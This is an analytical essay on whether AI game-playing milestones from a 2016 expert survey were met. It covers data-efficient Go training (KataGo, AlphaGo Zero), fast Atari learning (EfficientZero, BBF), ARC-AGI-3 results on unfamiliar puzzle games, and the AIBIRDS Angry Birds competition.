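KataGo's developer, David Wu, measured its strength in games against other programs and then assigned approximate human levels. The comparison with humans relies partly on ELF OpenGo, a program that Facebook built using AlphaZero's method. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), ELF won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

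AlphaGo Zero would have played its first 50,000 games in about 45 minutes. It still played like a beginner after three hours and four times as many games, so it can't have been anywhere near professional strength at 50,000.

KataGo learned faster early on, and its published ratings allow a rough estimate. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead gives a player about a 75% chance of winning. KataGo gained 426 points between 400,000 games and a million, or about 320 for each doubling. Going from 50,000 games to 400,000 takes three doublings, so at the same rate the 50,000-game version would be nearly 1,000 points weaker than the 400,000-game version, which played like a strong amateur. It would beat that version about once in 260 games. Programs often improve faster at the start of training, so the gap could be even wider. This extrapolation goes well beyond the data, but an error of several hundred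 points would still leave the program far below Lee Sedol.

### KataGo saved computing more than games

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF with about a fiftieth of the computing. KataGo needed 1.4 years of work by a single graphics processor, while ELF needed about 74. But this milestone concerns the number of training games, and KataGo's savings there were smaller. It used 4.2 million games, only 14% fewer than AlphaGo Zero in its short run and a fifth as many as the 2017 version of AlphaZero.

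One of Wu's main techniques uses more games to save computing. Each game gives the network only one result, win or loss, from which to learn who is ahead, so it needs many games to learn this well. Learning which moves are good, however, requires deep searches, which take a lot of computing. Wu therefore had KataGo search deeply on a quarter of the turns and quickly on the rest, and train only on the positions it had searched deeply. This let KataGo finish more games with the same computers. The technique works very well for a developer with fewer than 30 processors, but a lab trying to meet the survey's condition would want to use fewer games, even if that took more computing.

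Other changes did help KataGo learn more from each game. The most effective was to have the network predict the final score and who would own each point on the board at the end. The result of a game alone doesn't show which part of the board caused a loss. If the network also learns that it misjudged who would own the lower left corner, it can correct that specific mistake. When Wu removed these extra predictions in a two-day test, KataGo took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

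Besides the mixture of deep and quick searches, he tested five other changes in the same way. Multiplied together, their effects reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 6.6. The tests kept the amount of search per turn the same, so the changes should reduce the number of games needed by roughly the same factor. KataGo's total number of games is still close to AlphaGo Zero's, probably because KataGo searched much less on each move and so learned less from each one.

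KataGo's total also includes games on small boards, and excluding them would help its case. At first only 37.5% of its games were on the full 19-by-19 board, and that share rose to half after two days. The rest were on boards as small as 9 by 9. A strict count should include these smaller games, because they were still games of Go and KataGo learned from them. Even without them, KataGo played about 2 million games in all, or 40 times the survey's allowance. It had played about 375,000 of those full-size games, more than seven professional lifetimes' worth, by the time it reached the level of a strong professional.

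### What counts as a game?

The milestone seems precise because it contains a number, but graders could still disagree about what belongs in the count.

AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations per move, so it examines up to 1,600 positions for each one that appears on the board. In 50,000 games, it would examine about as many positions as 80 million played games contain, which is close to AlphaGo's supposed total. If searched positions counted, the program would reach the 50,000-game limit after about 31 games. The survey team can't have meant to count them, since professionals also read out variations that never appear on the board and the question counts only the games they have played.

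But this creates a loophole. A lab could search each move of its 50,000 games a thousand times more deeply than AlphaGo Zero did. It could also search millions of separate positions and train on the results without finishing a game. KataGo did this on a small scale. In 2.5% of positions, it tried an alternative move, searched the resulting position and learned from the search, usually without playing on. A program that did this on a huge scale would meet the literal wording, but few respondents would have called it an efficient learner.

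The wording doesn't forbid training on records of other players' games, but each recorded game should count towards the limit. Human games are a good way to start. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to predict moves from games by amateurs, and it was stronger than AlphaGo Zero early in training. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, by which time AlphaGo Zero had played about 1.6 million games. A sensible lab limited to 50,000 games would probably use good human records for many of them, whereas AlphaGo Zero's first batch came from an untrained network.

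The Go milestone doesn't explicitly allow training on other games, as the milestone on an unfamiliar computer game does. The word "only" also suggests that the limit covers all of the program's training games. A lab could argue that the question wasn't about chess, and that Lee had experience of many things besides Go. The omission looks more like an oversight than a ban, but it probably matters little here, because the rules and tactics of Go have little in common with those of most other games. A language model trained on internet text would be a harder case, because that text would probably include a great many records of Go games, and those should count toward the limit.

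Besides playing, professionals replay famous games, solve problems and review their own games with teachers. The survey's figure of 50,000 games leaves this study out, which makes the comparison unfair to the program. If Lee had studied three games for every one he played, a fair total would be 200,000. KataGo would still have needed five times as many, a million games, to reach the level of a strong professional. A person would have to play or study more than 90 games a day for 30 years to match that.

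The treatment of search is the only one of these ambiguities that could change the verdict by itself.

### What a training record can show

A training record can show that a certain number of games was enough, but not that fewer would have failed. Self-play games require only computing, so DeepMind and Wu had no reason to stop early to keep the total down.

The totals also leave out games that influenced the result. AlphaGo Zero tested each new version of its network in 400 games against the current best one, and the new version took over generating training games only if it won clearly. The short run had 700 such checkpoints, or about 280,000 test games, more than five times the survey's whole allowance. The program didn't train on these games, but they determined which network it would learn from. Silver and colleagues also tuned the search using an earlier training run, which isn't included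 in the 4.9 million. A strict test of the milestone would need a rule for these games too.

AlphaGo Zero's strength is easier to establish. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports no match against people, but the program's 100–0 win over the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee should be enough to show that it was stronger than the best players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed, with an attack on KataGo, that programs above human level can still lose to unusual strategies. This has little bearing on the milestone, which requires only that a program defeat the best players. It would matter if professionals learned such a strategy and regularly won with it.

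### Could a lab do it within a year?

None of the programs above qualifies on the strict reading, and Alexander also listed the milestone as unmet in 2023. KataGo was still a standard reference for efficient training in September 2026, when *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) called it the closest practical precedent for its own work. That is weak evidence that nobody has done far better at Go, since the paper is about chess and deals mainly with limited computing. To qualify, a newer program would have to reach professional strength with a twentieth of KataGo's games and also beat the best players.

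The lenient reading is harder to judge, because a rich lab could use more computation than KataGo did. Suppose it combined AlphaGo Zero's deep search with the changes that helped KataGo learn more from each game. If the whole 6.6-fold saving carried over, AlphaGo Zero would have passed the AlphaGo that beat Lee after about 370,000 games. That is about seven times the allowance, much closer than 98 times. This estimate is optimistic, because Wu measured the savings in short runs and they may overlap with the benefits of deeper search.

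To close the remaining gap, the lab could search even more deeply, start from human records, and train on each position more often. A game of Go lasts roughly 200 moves, so 50,000 games would provide about 10 million positions if the program searched all of them deeply. KataGo had trained on 55 million positions, five or six times as many, when it reached the level of a strong professional.

A network limited to 50,000 games would have only 50,000 results to learn from, whereas KataGo had learned from a million. Predicting who owns each point makes up for part of this, but the points in one game are closely related, so 361 of them provide far less information than 361 separate games. The network might also memorise its few games and learn little that applies to new ones. Wu saw signs of this in an informal test where KataGo searched deeply on every turn and therefore played fewer games. The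 network overfitted badly until he let it train on a larger store of past positions.

Unlimited search might overcome these problems, because a deep enough search gives a good estimate of who is winning before the game ends. A lab that fully used the loophole, replacing games with enormous amounts of computing to search millions of positions outside its 50,000 games, would probably succeed within a year. If the limit is on experience, as the comparison with Lee Sedol suggests, the published results give no good reason to think that a lab could have met it by mid-2026, though no failed attempt confirms that it was out of reach.

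### The forecast so far

If no less-known program has met the condition, the respondents who named probabilities did best. Their 10% chance by mid-2026 gives a Brier score of 0.01. The respondents who named years gave a 50% chance by the end of 2024 and a 90% chance by late 2035. A straight line between those dates gives about 55% for mid-2026, which would score 0.31. They were too optimistic, but not badly so, because they left a 10% chance that the milestone would take until after late 2035.

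The aggregate date of 2034 can't be judged yet, and progress since the survey doesn't strongly favour it over a later one. The number of games needed for superhuman play fell steeply between 2016 and 2017, then stayed at about 2.5 million in KataGo's run two years later, which used much less computing. If developers continue to use training games freely, the milestone could remain unmet on the strict reading long after a lab could have reached it.

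## Fast learning: twenty minutes of Atari and ten minutes of an unfamiliar game

Two more of the survey's game milestones limit practice, to minutes rather than a professional's lifetime of games. One requires a program to outperform human novices on half of Atari games "after only 20 minutes of training play time", with no game-specific knowledge. Respondents who named years gave it an even chance by mid-2021. The other requires a program to play a randomly selected computer game, "including difficult ones", about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of practice, though it may train on other games first. Respondents who named years gave it an even chance by mid-2026.

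No published result shows a system meeting either wording by December 2026. But the best Atari programs beat a professional tester on about half of the standard test games after two hours of play, and in September 2026 a general-purpose model roughly matched first-time human players on puzzle games that were new to both. These results make both verdicts close on the lenient reading.

### Twenty minutes in frames and steps

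The Atari 2600 runs at 60 frames a second, so twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames. Programs usually choose an action once every four frames, which gives them 18,000 decisions, or steps.

Most research on fast learning in Atari allows more than the survey's twenty minutes. The Atari 100K test gives a program 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) converts this to 111 minutes, which is about 5.6 times the survey's limit. Researchers like this amount because the professional tester behind the usual human baseline also practised each game for about two hours.

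Two hours is far less than the "hundreds of hours" the survey question gave for the deep Q-network, and the amount of play programs needed fell quickly in the first years after the survey. In early 2017 Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, predicted with 70% confidence that by the end of that year some program would match A3C, a 2016 system, using 5% as much data. Brundage (2018) reports in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that a program called Rainbow did so, though he and the Atari researcher he consulted had to judge this partly by eye from published graphs.

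### How EfficientZero learns from two hours of play

EfficientZero was the first program to beat the human baseline on average in the two-hour test. Ye, Liu and colleagues built it by modifying DeepMind's MuZero and described it in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021).

AlphaGo Zero can look ahead because its programmers gave it the rules of Go. An Atari program receives only the screen and the score, so MuZero and EfficientZero learn a substitute for the rules. One neural network turns the latest screens into a list of numbers, called a state. A second network takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the reward. Others estimate which actions are promising and how many points will follow. Before each move, EfficientZero runs 50 simulations inside this learned model, using a search much like AlphaGo Zero's, and then trains its networks to match the search's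 results. It can therefore try many sequences of moves without using up any of its two hours of play.

MuZero's search needs a good model, and two hours of play isn't enough to learn one. After that much play, its median score across the 26 games was 23% of the human baseline. Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero.

EfficientZero's most important change to MuZero gives the model more to learn from. MuZero learns how a game works only by predicting rewards, future points and good moves. These are a few numbers per step, and in many games the reward is usually zero. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the actual screen. A state contains at least a few hundred numbers, so every step provides a detailed correction, even when the reward is zero.

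EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next few steps, whereas MuZero predicts the reward at each step. The exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. If a Pong player has stopped moving and the ball is heading past the paddle, the player will clearly lose the point, but it is hard to say in which frame. MuZero's small errors in predicting each step's reward add up as the search goes deeper. Predicting the total makes the exact frame matter less.

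The last change deals with old records. A program with little data has to reuse its early games, which it played badly. Suppose it once reached a good position and then wasted it. The recorded rewards would make the position look worthless, although the current program could now score from it. EfficientZero therefore estimates the value of a recorded position as

*z* = *u*₀ + γ*u*₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹*u*ₗ₋₁ + γˡ*v*

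where the *u*s are the rewards it actually received over the next *l* steps, γ is the discount on later rewards, and *v* is a fresh estimate, from a new search, of the position reached after those steps. For recent games *l* can be as high as five. For older games it is smaller, so the estimate relies less on what the weaker program did.

With all three changes, EfficientZero's median score was 109% of the baseline. When Ye and colleagues removed one change at a time, the median fell to 34% without the comparison of states, 55% without the predicted totals and 84% without the correction for old records.

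### Scores on the two-hour test

Schwarzer and colleagues' program, BBF, does almost as well without planning. It uses a much larger network than earlier programs of its kind and updates it eight times per step, while the deep Q-network made one update every four steps. Training this much on so little play would normally make a network fit its first experiences too closely. BBF counters this by periodically resetting part of its network and relearning from the stored games. Like EfficientZero, it also learns to predict future states.

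EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the original to robot-control tasks and changes the search. The paper's table of scores allows a comparison across the 26 games. The last two columns below count the games each program would win against a human with only a half or a quarter of the tester's lead over random play.

| Program | Mean score | Median score | Games above the tester | Games above half the tester's level | Games above a quarter |
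|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 44% | 14% | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% | 15 | 16 | 20 |

Two programs outscored the tester on at least half of the 26 games, but their scores were very uneven. EfficientZero V2 scored 61,810 on Asterix, where the tester scored 8,503, but only 100 on Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571. It never scored in Freeway.

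Progress on the test has been slow since 2021, though researchers were still using it in November 2026. That month, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) averaged the predictions of five BBF networks. The combined program reached 96% of the human baseline, compared with 84% for a version of BBF that uses less computation. Both figures are averages of the middle half of all results, which limits the influence of games with extreme scores. The combined program needed about eight times as much computation. Newer programs don't always score higher. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports 17 points on Breakout for its method, while EfficientZero scored 414 in 2021.

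### What the test leaves out

Even if a program passed the two-hour test in only twenty minutes, that would not settle the survey's question, because the test covers 26 games, which is less than half of the usual benchmark. Schwarzer and colleagues count 55 games in the full suite, so a program would have to win on at least 28. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the 26 as games that don't require advanced exploration or memory. When Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF on the other 29, they found them significantly harder.

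Across all 55 games, BBF after two hours of play roughly matched the deep Q-network after 256 hours. The deep Q-network beat testers on 47% of its games, so BBF probably beat them on about half. By 2023, then, AI could do roughly what the milestone describes, but it had nearly six times as much play and was compared with stronger human players.

Nobody seems to have published a full set of novice scores, so it is hard to say how much stronger a practised tester is than a novice. The table gives some idea of how much a weaker opponent would help. Against an opponent at a quarter of the tester's level, BBF wins 21 games instead of 12. EfficientZero wins only four more, because it is hardly better than random play on most of the games it loses.

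The ban on game-specific knowledge is a smaller difficulty. EfficientZero treats the loss of a life as the end of a game during training, which is one of the hints that critics of Atari research had objected to in 2019. Ye and colleagues also developed it on the same 26 games they used to report its results. BBF has a better claim to satisfying the ban, since its design choices helped even more on the 29 games outside that set, and it did about equally well when the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action.

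### Has anyone tried twenty minutes?

The closest published result is a learning curve for BBF. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that researchers can compare programs after as few as 20,000 steps, which is 22 minutes of play. They plotted the progress of a version of BBF that uses less computation on the 26 games. By 50,000 steps, or 56 minutes, it had overtaken every recent program they compared it with, although those had trained for the full 100,000. But the curve shows a combined score measured against the tester, not how many games BBF would win against novices after 22 minutes.

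The curve probably understates what is possible in twenty minutes. BBF's developers chose its settings for a two-hour run of 100,000 steps, and a program designed for twenty minutes, or 18,000 steps, should do better at that point. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a program that learns games from the screen within 10,000 steps. Built-in assumptions about how objects behave help it learn faster, but its games were much simpler than most Atari titles.

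BBF reached the human baseline on the 26 games with about a fifth of the play that its predecessor, SR-SPR, needed. Another improvement of that size would be enough, because it would bring the two-hour results down to roughly twenty minutes. None has followed in the three and a half years since, which is some evidence that it is hard. It is weak evidence about the largest labs, though, because much of the later work came from university groups with little computing power. Feigenbaum and colleagues, for example, didn't have enough to run BBF at its best setting.

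Researchers working on Atari 100K start each game with an untrained network, so their programs spend part of their two hours learning to pick out moving objects. The survey's wording doesn't require this, so a rich lab could also train its program on other Atari games first. The program would still know nothing specific about the next game, but it would have learned what a ball or an enemy usually looks like.

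A language model can also write the player as an ordinary computer program and revise it after each attempt. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) reports a perfect 21 points in Pong with this method, against 14.59 for the human baseline. Training took 43 minutes of computing time, which can't be compared directly with the survey's twenty minutes of play. The experiment covered only three games, and the researchers gave the model some written guidance about how to play.

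### Tests on games that nobody has played before

For the milestone on an unfamiliar game, the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. AI systems play small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. They aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by trying actions. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the earlier mechanics in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, with 183 levels in total. The foundation keeps another 55 games for its own tests and 55 more for a competition.

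The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a limit of 115%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and a program 100, for which the program scores 1%. A system gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish. The human figure is an upper-median result, so it is at least as demanding as the survey's "human novice".

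AI systems did badly at first. In the foundation's 2025 preview, which had six games, more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games, while the best AI system scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That system learned by trial and error and was allowed far more than the survey's ten minutes. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives the limit as 96,000 steps per game, at ten steps a second. Ten minutes at that speed would be 6,000 steps.

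General-purpose language models improved quickly in 2026, partly because developers changed how the models kept track of a game:

| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 preview | StochasticGoose, a reinforcement learning program | 12.58% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning | About three times its earlier score |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, foundation's standard setup | 62.7% |
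| Reported October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with a "Provider Adapter" | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs, winner of the offline competition | 72.56% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra with a "Provider Adapter" | 100% |

The July result shows how much the setup matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history when the history grew too long. Without that earlier reasoning, a player has to keep working out the rules again, which uses up actions. On one public game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

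ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% score on the foundation's own 55 test games. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. If Astra had finished every level with equal efficiency, the score would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline, but it may have been more efficient on some levels and failed others. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model reached 99.9% with a different setup, the "Provider Adapter", which presumably gives the model memory features like those OpenAI described in July. The higher figure is the relevant one for the survey's question, since a lab trying to meet the milestone would use whatever setup worked best.

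*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the winning competition entries are open source and run offline. Teams with far less money than OpenAI can therefore build systems that learn many of these games efficiently.

The remaining difficulty in early 2026 may have had more to do with seeing the games than with discovering their rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games into short strings of text, as far as possible. People are more efficient than AI systems on the original games, but they were not more efficient than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the text versions. Five imperfect conversions are a small sample, but the later scores fit this explanation.

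### Are puzzle games a fair sample of computer games?

ARC-AGI-3 tests fast learning well, but it covers a narrow range of games. All of them are silent, use small grids, and change only when the player makes a move. The survey question was about a "randomly selected computer game", and a random sample of the games people buy would include many with fast action, three-dimensional scenes or long stories.

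AI systems have done much worse on games of that kind. *VideoGameBench*, a 2025 test, asked models to play popular commercial games, and most made little progress, according to *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026). *AtariBench* is a simpler test that gives general-purpose models 30 seconds on each of 20 Atari games, but the models still struggle. On 16 of the games, Fu and colleagues could compare the models with programs trained specifically for that game, which came first on 14.

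The models were weakest at following movement. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 said a car was to the chicken's right when the car had already passed to the left. Fu and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the direction of movement and similar facts in short sequences of frames, and the models answered correctly only 47% to 74% of the time.

*AtariBench* has no human scores, so it doesn't show how the models compare with novices. Beating a program trained extensively on a game is much harder than matching someone who has played for ten minutes. The models in the test are also older than GPT-6 Astra.

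*PlayTrain* (2026) compares people with two standard reinforcement learning methods that learn each game from scratch, using eight newly generated games. On six of them, at least one method eventually matched the average score people reached in 100 seconds of play. This took a million steps on one game, or about 14 hours at the speed people played, and 81 million on another, or about 47 days. The milestone allows training on other games, and without that training a program would have little chance of reaching a novice's level in ten minutes.

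The word "difficult" may matter less than it seems. After ten minutes with a complicated strategy game, a novice has barely finished the tutorial and plays terribly. Matching that novice may be easier for a program than matching a novice at a simple action game, where most people are competent within a minute. Levermore labels the milestone "Win any random computer game", which makes it sound far harder than it is.

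### Does a model that has read about a game have "game-specific knowledge"?

Most respondents in 2016 probably imagined a network that began with no knowledge of the world. Current language models are trained on a large part of the internet, including manuals and strategy guides for most well-known games. If such a model beats a novice after twenty minutes of Atari, it may have learned little from those twenty minutes.

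One argument for counting a general model's result is that nobody deliberately gave the model knowledge of the game. The ban on game-specific knowledge targeted programmers who build in facts about a particular game, whereas a general model gets the same training whichever game it later plays. Human novices also start out knowing a lot, such as that keys open doors and that falling off a cliff is bad, and they may have watched a friend play.

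This is convincing for general knowledge but not for strategy guides. Someone who has memorised the map of Pitfall is no longer a novice, even if they have never played it. The wording rules out such knowledge even if a program picked it up by accident. A strict grader should therefore reject a model that has read about the Atari game it is playing, unless there is good evidence that it didn't use what it had read. *AtariBench* wouldn't qualify in any case, because its prompts explain each game's objective and controls.

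The wording for the unfamiliar game is looser. It limits how long the system may play the game and allows training on other games, but it doesn't mention reading about it. Read literally, it would let a model study every guide to the game before its ten minutes began. That would make the comparison with a novice pointless and the answer dependent on how famous the chosen game was. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 has beaten Pokémon FireRed, but that is one of the most thoroughly documented games, so it is poor evidence about games in general.

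Researchers can avoid the dispute by using games that could not have been in any model's training data, which is the main advantage of ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games. A lab could also disguise an old game by changing its pictures, its name and some of its rules. If a model's score then fell much more than a novice's, the model would have been relying on training data about the original game.

The dispute may affect the Atari verdict less than one would expect. Fu and colleagues had another model examine the failures in *AtariBench*, and it rarely attributed them to a misunderstanding of the rules. The models usually identified what they were supposed to do but misjudged where something was moving, and a strategy guide doesn't help much with that.

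### Does the clock stop while the program thinks?

Both milestones measure practice by the time spent in the game, which the Atari wording calls "training play time" and the other calls "game time". A program that plays for twenty minutes and then trains for a day on recordings of that play therefore stays within the Atari limit. EfficientZero and BBF both depend on this. BBF needs about ten hours of computing to learn from less than two hours of play.

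Pausing in the middle of play is more questionable. In Assault, an enemy shot can appear and hit the player within a fifth of a second. Fu and colleagues pause the game while a model works out its next actions, because otherwise the test would mostly measure how fast the model responds. The novice gets no such pause, so a program that needs one may have learned the game in ten minutes, but it isn't playing "about as well as a human novice" under the same conditions.

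A sensible rule would stop the clock during practice but not during the final test. This wouldn't affect ARC-AGI-3, because its games don't advance until the player moves, even when the player is human. GPT-6 Astra had unlimited time for each move and seems to have used a lot of it, since the standard run cost $26,000, or about $470 per game.

The rule would disqualify the models in *AtariBench*, but a lab could get around this by having a slow model study the game during practice, then write a fast program or train a small network to play it. The code-writing experiment with Pong works this way. Extra thinking time also helped surprisingly little for the models Fu and colleagues tested. On their multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 got 86% right at its low reasoning setting and 82% at its high one.

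### The two forecasts in late 2026

Levermore marked both milestones as false in early 2023, and on a strict reading both are still unmet. Nobody has published a program that beats novices on half of the Atari games after twenty minutes, or shown that a system can match novices within ten minutes on randomly chosen computer games, including difficult ones. Both verdicts are provisional until mid-2027.

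On the lenient reading, the Atari milestone was probably not feasible by mid-2021. A lab that started then would have had until mid-2022, and EfficientZero, the best method available by that time, needed two hours. The aggregate date, the start of 2023, also looks too early. This is less clear, because BBF appeared a few months later and the opponents only have to be novices. By mid-2026 a lab would have had much better tools, including practice on other Atari games and models that can write and test a game-playing program. It seems somewhat more likely than not that a lab starting then could have met the milestone as worded within a year. This verdict is much less secure than the one for Agent57, which had already beaten the human baseline on all 57 benchmark games.

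On a lenient reading, the verdict for the unfamiliar game depends on the kind of game. GPT-6 Astra's results came within a few months of the survey's ten-year mark, so matching first-time players at new puzzle games was feasible by mid-2026. Fast action games have no comparable result, and the models of early 2026 had trouble following a moving ball. A random selection would include many such games, so the milestone as a whole was probably still not feasible. Even so, given the pace of improvement on ARC-AGI-3, the aggregate date of late 2028 looks more likely to be too late than too early.

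The two groups of respondents stand to gain or lose very different amounts from these verdicts:

| Milestone | Respondents | Chance given for mid-2026 | Brier score if feasible | Brier score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari in twenty minutes | Named years | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Atari in twenty minutes | Named probabilities | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Unfamiliar computer game | Named years | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
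| Unfamiliar computer game | Named probabilities | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

On the strict reading, the respondents who named probabilities did better on both milestones. On the lenient reading, they did worse on Atari, because the other group's score rises from one of the worst possible to nearly perfect. That change depends on a single uncertain judgment about what a lab could have built.

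## Angry Birds: the results of a yearly competition

The survey's Angry Birds milestone was to "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players." Respondents who named years gave it a 50% chance by mid-2020 and a 90% chance by mid-2022. Those who named probabilities gave it a 90% chance by mid-2026. The aggregate date, mid-2019, is the earliest for any of the seven games, and researchers who answered the same question in 2022 also expected this task to be achieved first. As of December 2026, no program is known to have done it.

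When Alexander graded the survey in 2023, Angry Birds was the only one of the 32 milestones to have missed its 90% date. This is weak evidence that the respondents forecast well, because only three milestones had a 90% date before 2023: Angry Birds, poker, and grouping unfamiliar objects.

AIBIRDS, a yearly competition mentioned in the survey question, has the same goal as this milestone, so there is a long public record of attempts. Most attempts came from small university teams, and people who grade the forecast disagree about what the teams' failures show.

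### Why the game is hard for a program

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot at towers of wood, ice and stone, and wins a level by destroying all the pigs in and around them. The birds come in a fixed order, and some have a power that the player triggers by tapping the screen while the bird is in the air. For example, a yellow bird speeds up and a blue one splits into three. Players earn points for damage and for each unused bird. Young children can learn the game within minutes, which may be why researchers expected programs to master it so soon.

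*AIBIRDS* (Renz, 2015), written by the competition's organiser, compares the game with chess. A chess program can calculate exactly what position each move will produce. An Angry Birds program gets only what is on the screen, as a human player does, so it has to predict how the bird will bounce and which blocks will fall without having the weights, friction and other numbers that the game uses to calculate the result.

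The choice of shot is also continuous. Even if a program considered only 90 angles and ten moments to tap, it would have 900 possible shots and about 730 million sequences of three. It can try very few of these during a competition, because one attempt at a level may take two or three minutes. Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023) estimate in *AI Birds* that finalists get two to five tries at each level. Their program, BamBirds, has won the competition three times.

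Small mistakes can ruin a shot. If a program misjudges the position of the slingshot by more than a few pixels, the bird may drop off it. Errors also build up, because each shot changes the structure that the next one must hit. If every shot had a 70% chance of working as planned, a three-shot plan would succeed 34% of the time.

On some levels, taking the best-looking shot first can also make a program fail. In one that Wolter and colleagues describe, the player has a blue bird and then a yellow one. The yellow bird can smash through both of the wooden pillars protecting a pig. The blue bird can break only one, which brings down stones and makes the level impossible to finish, so the player has to waste the blue bird. BamBirds can't predict this, but it can discover it by failing and trying again.

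### What the entrants tried

The organisers give each team software that finds the objects on the screen and calculates how to hit a chosen target. They also provide a "naive agent", which fires at a random pig. Teams add their own way of choosing shots. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) sorts these methods into three groups.

Most programs follow rules about which targets are promising. BamBirds turns the picture into statements such as "this ice block supports that stone", then looks for useful shots, such as destroying a support so that whatever rests on it falls on a pig. Eagle's Wing, the 2017 winner, chooses among five strategies, including aiming for exposed pigs, explosives or the blocks at the bottom of a building. It learned when to use each one from a small set of practice levels. Such programs struggle when a level requires something their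 designers didn't think of.

Other programs simulate shots before choosing one. IHSEV, a French entry, rebuilds the level in a physics simulator, tries many angles and tap times, and picks the shot that destroys the most pigs. This can produce solutions that no rule would suggest. But the simulator doesn't match the game exactly, and a small difference can decide whether a tower falls. In 2016, IHSEV outscored BamBirds in the quarter-final and semi-final but lost the final by 451,250 points to 288,720. Wolter and colleagues think this happened because levels get more complex in later rounds, where simulation is less reliable. IHSEV had the highest score in the same two rounds in 2017 and again lost the final, which fits their explanation.

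The third approach, reinforcement learning, has done worst. AngryBNU scored nearly as well as the naive agent on levels teams could practise on, but scored no points on the new levels of the 2017 competition. A year later, DQ-Birds solved three of the eight levels in its quarter-final and scored 185,869 points, less than half the winner's total. *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019) calls this the best result so far for a program based on neural networks. According to the competition's website, as reproduced in *Angry AI Birds* (2022), no program that used deep learning had ever reached a semi-final.

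The naive agent won the first competition, in 2012, and five years later it outscored six of the ten entrants on 42 levels of the original game. Its success depends on retries, because a program that keeps firing at random pigs will eventually make a lucky shot. Verma, Ge and Renz (2016), in *Creating a New Angry Birds Competition Track*, tested this with a contest in which two programs took alternate shots and couldn't replay a level. Both versions of the naive agent scored zero, while IHSEV won with 127,610 points.

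### Programs against people

In each round of the main competition, programs have a limited time (30 minutes in 2017) to play eight new levels. They can replay a level any number of times within that limit, and only their best score on it counts. The organisers then test the best programs against people, mostly attendees of the host conference. In 2017, each person had ten minutes to play four new levels, and the top four programs then played the same levels with the same time limit.

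The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine* reported that humans won the first contest, in Sydney. *Hi-Phy* (2021), which introduces a physical-reasoning test based on the game, states that no program has outperformed humans since then, and that the organisers have checked this after every competition.

| Year | Winning program | How programs compared with people |
|---|---|---|
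| 2012 | Naive agent | People won |
| 2013 | One that switched between several strategies | Programs were clearly better than beginners |
| 2014 | Datalab | The best programs were in the top third of human players |
| 2015 | Datalab | People stayed ahead |
| 2016 | BamBirds | People stayed ahead |
| 2017 | Eagle's Wing | 44 of 45 people beat every program |
| 2018 | Eagle's Wing (2017 version) | People stayed ahead |
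| 2019 | BamBirds | People stayed ahead |
| 2021 | A modified copy of the 2019 BamBirds | Still not close to human performance, according to Wolter and colleagues |

The programs probably didn't get worse between 2014 and 2017. The organisers had made the levels harder for them, and different people took part, so the table doesn't show whether programs were gaining on people. Several levels in the 2017 competition required a non-obvious first shot. In one, the player had to knock out wooden supports so that stone blocks would fall and expose a pig. Stephenson and colleagues say people can easily see this, but none of the ten programs solved the level.

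The 2017 challenge is the only one in the table with detailed scores. The best program, PlanA+, solved three of the four levels and scored 73,540 points, while the best human scored 178,290. Eagle's Wing, which had just won the main competition, came third among the programs. Four levels are too few to rank the programs reliably, but luck can't explain why 44 of the 45 people beat every program.

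In July 2019, Renz, Ge and colleagues asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* whether AI could overtake people that year. BamBirds won the 2019 competition, but its developers wrote in the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* that beating human champions would still take some time.

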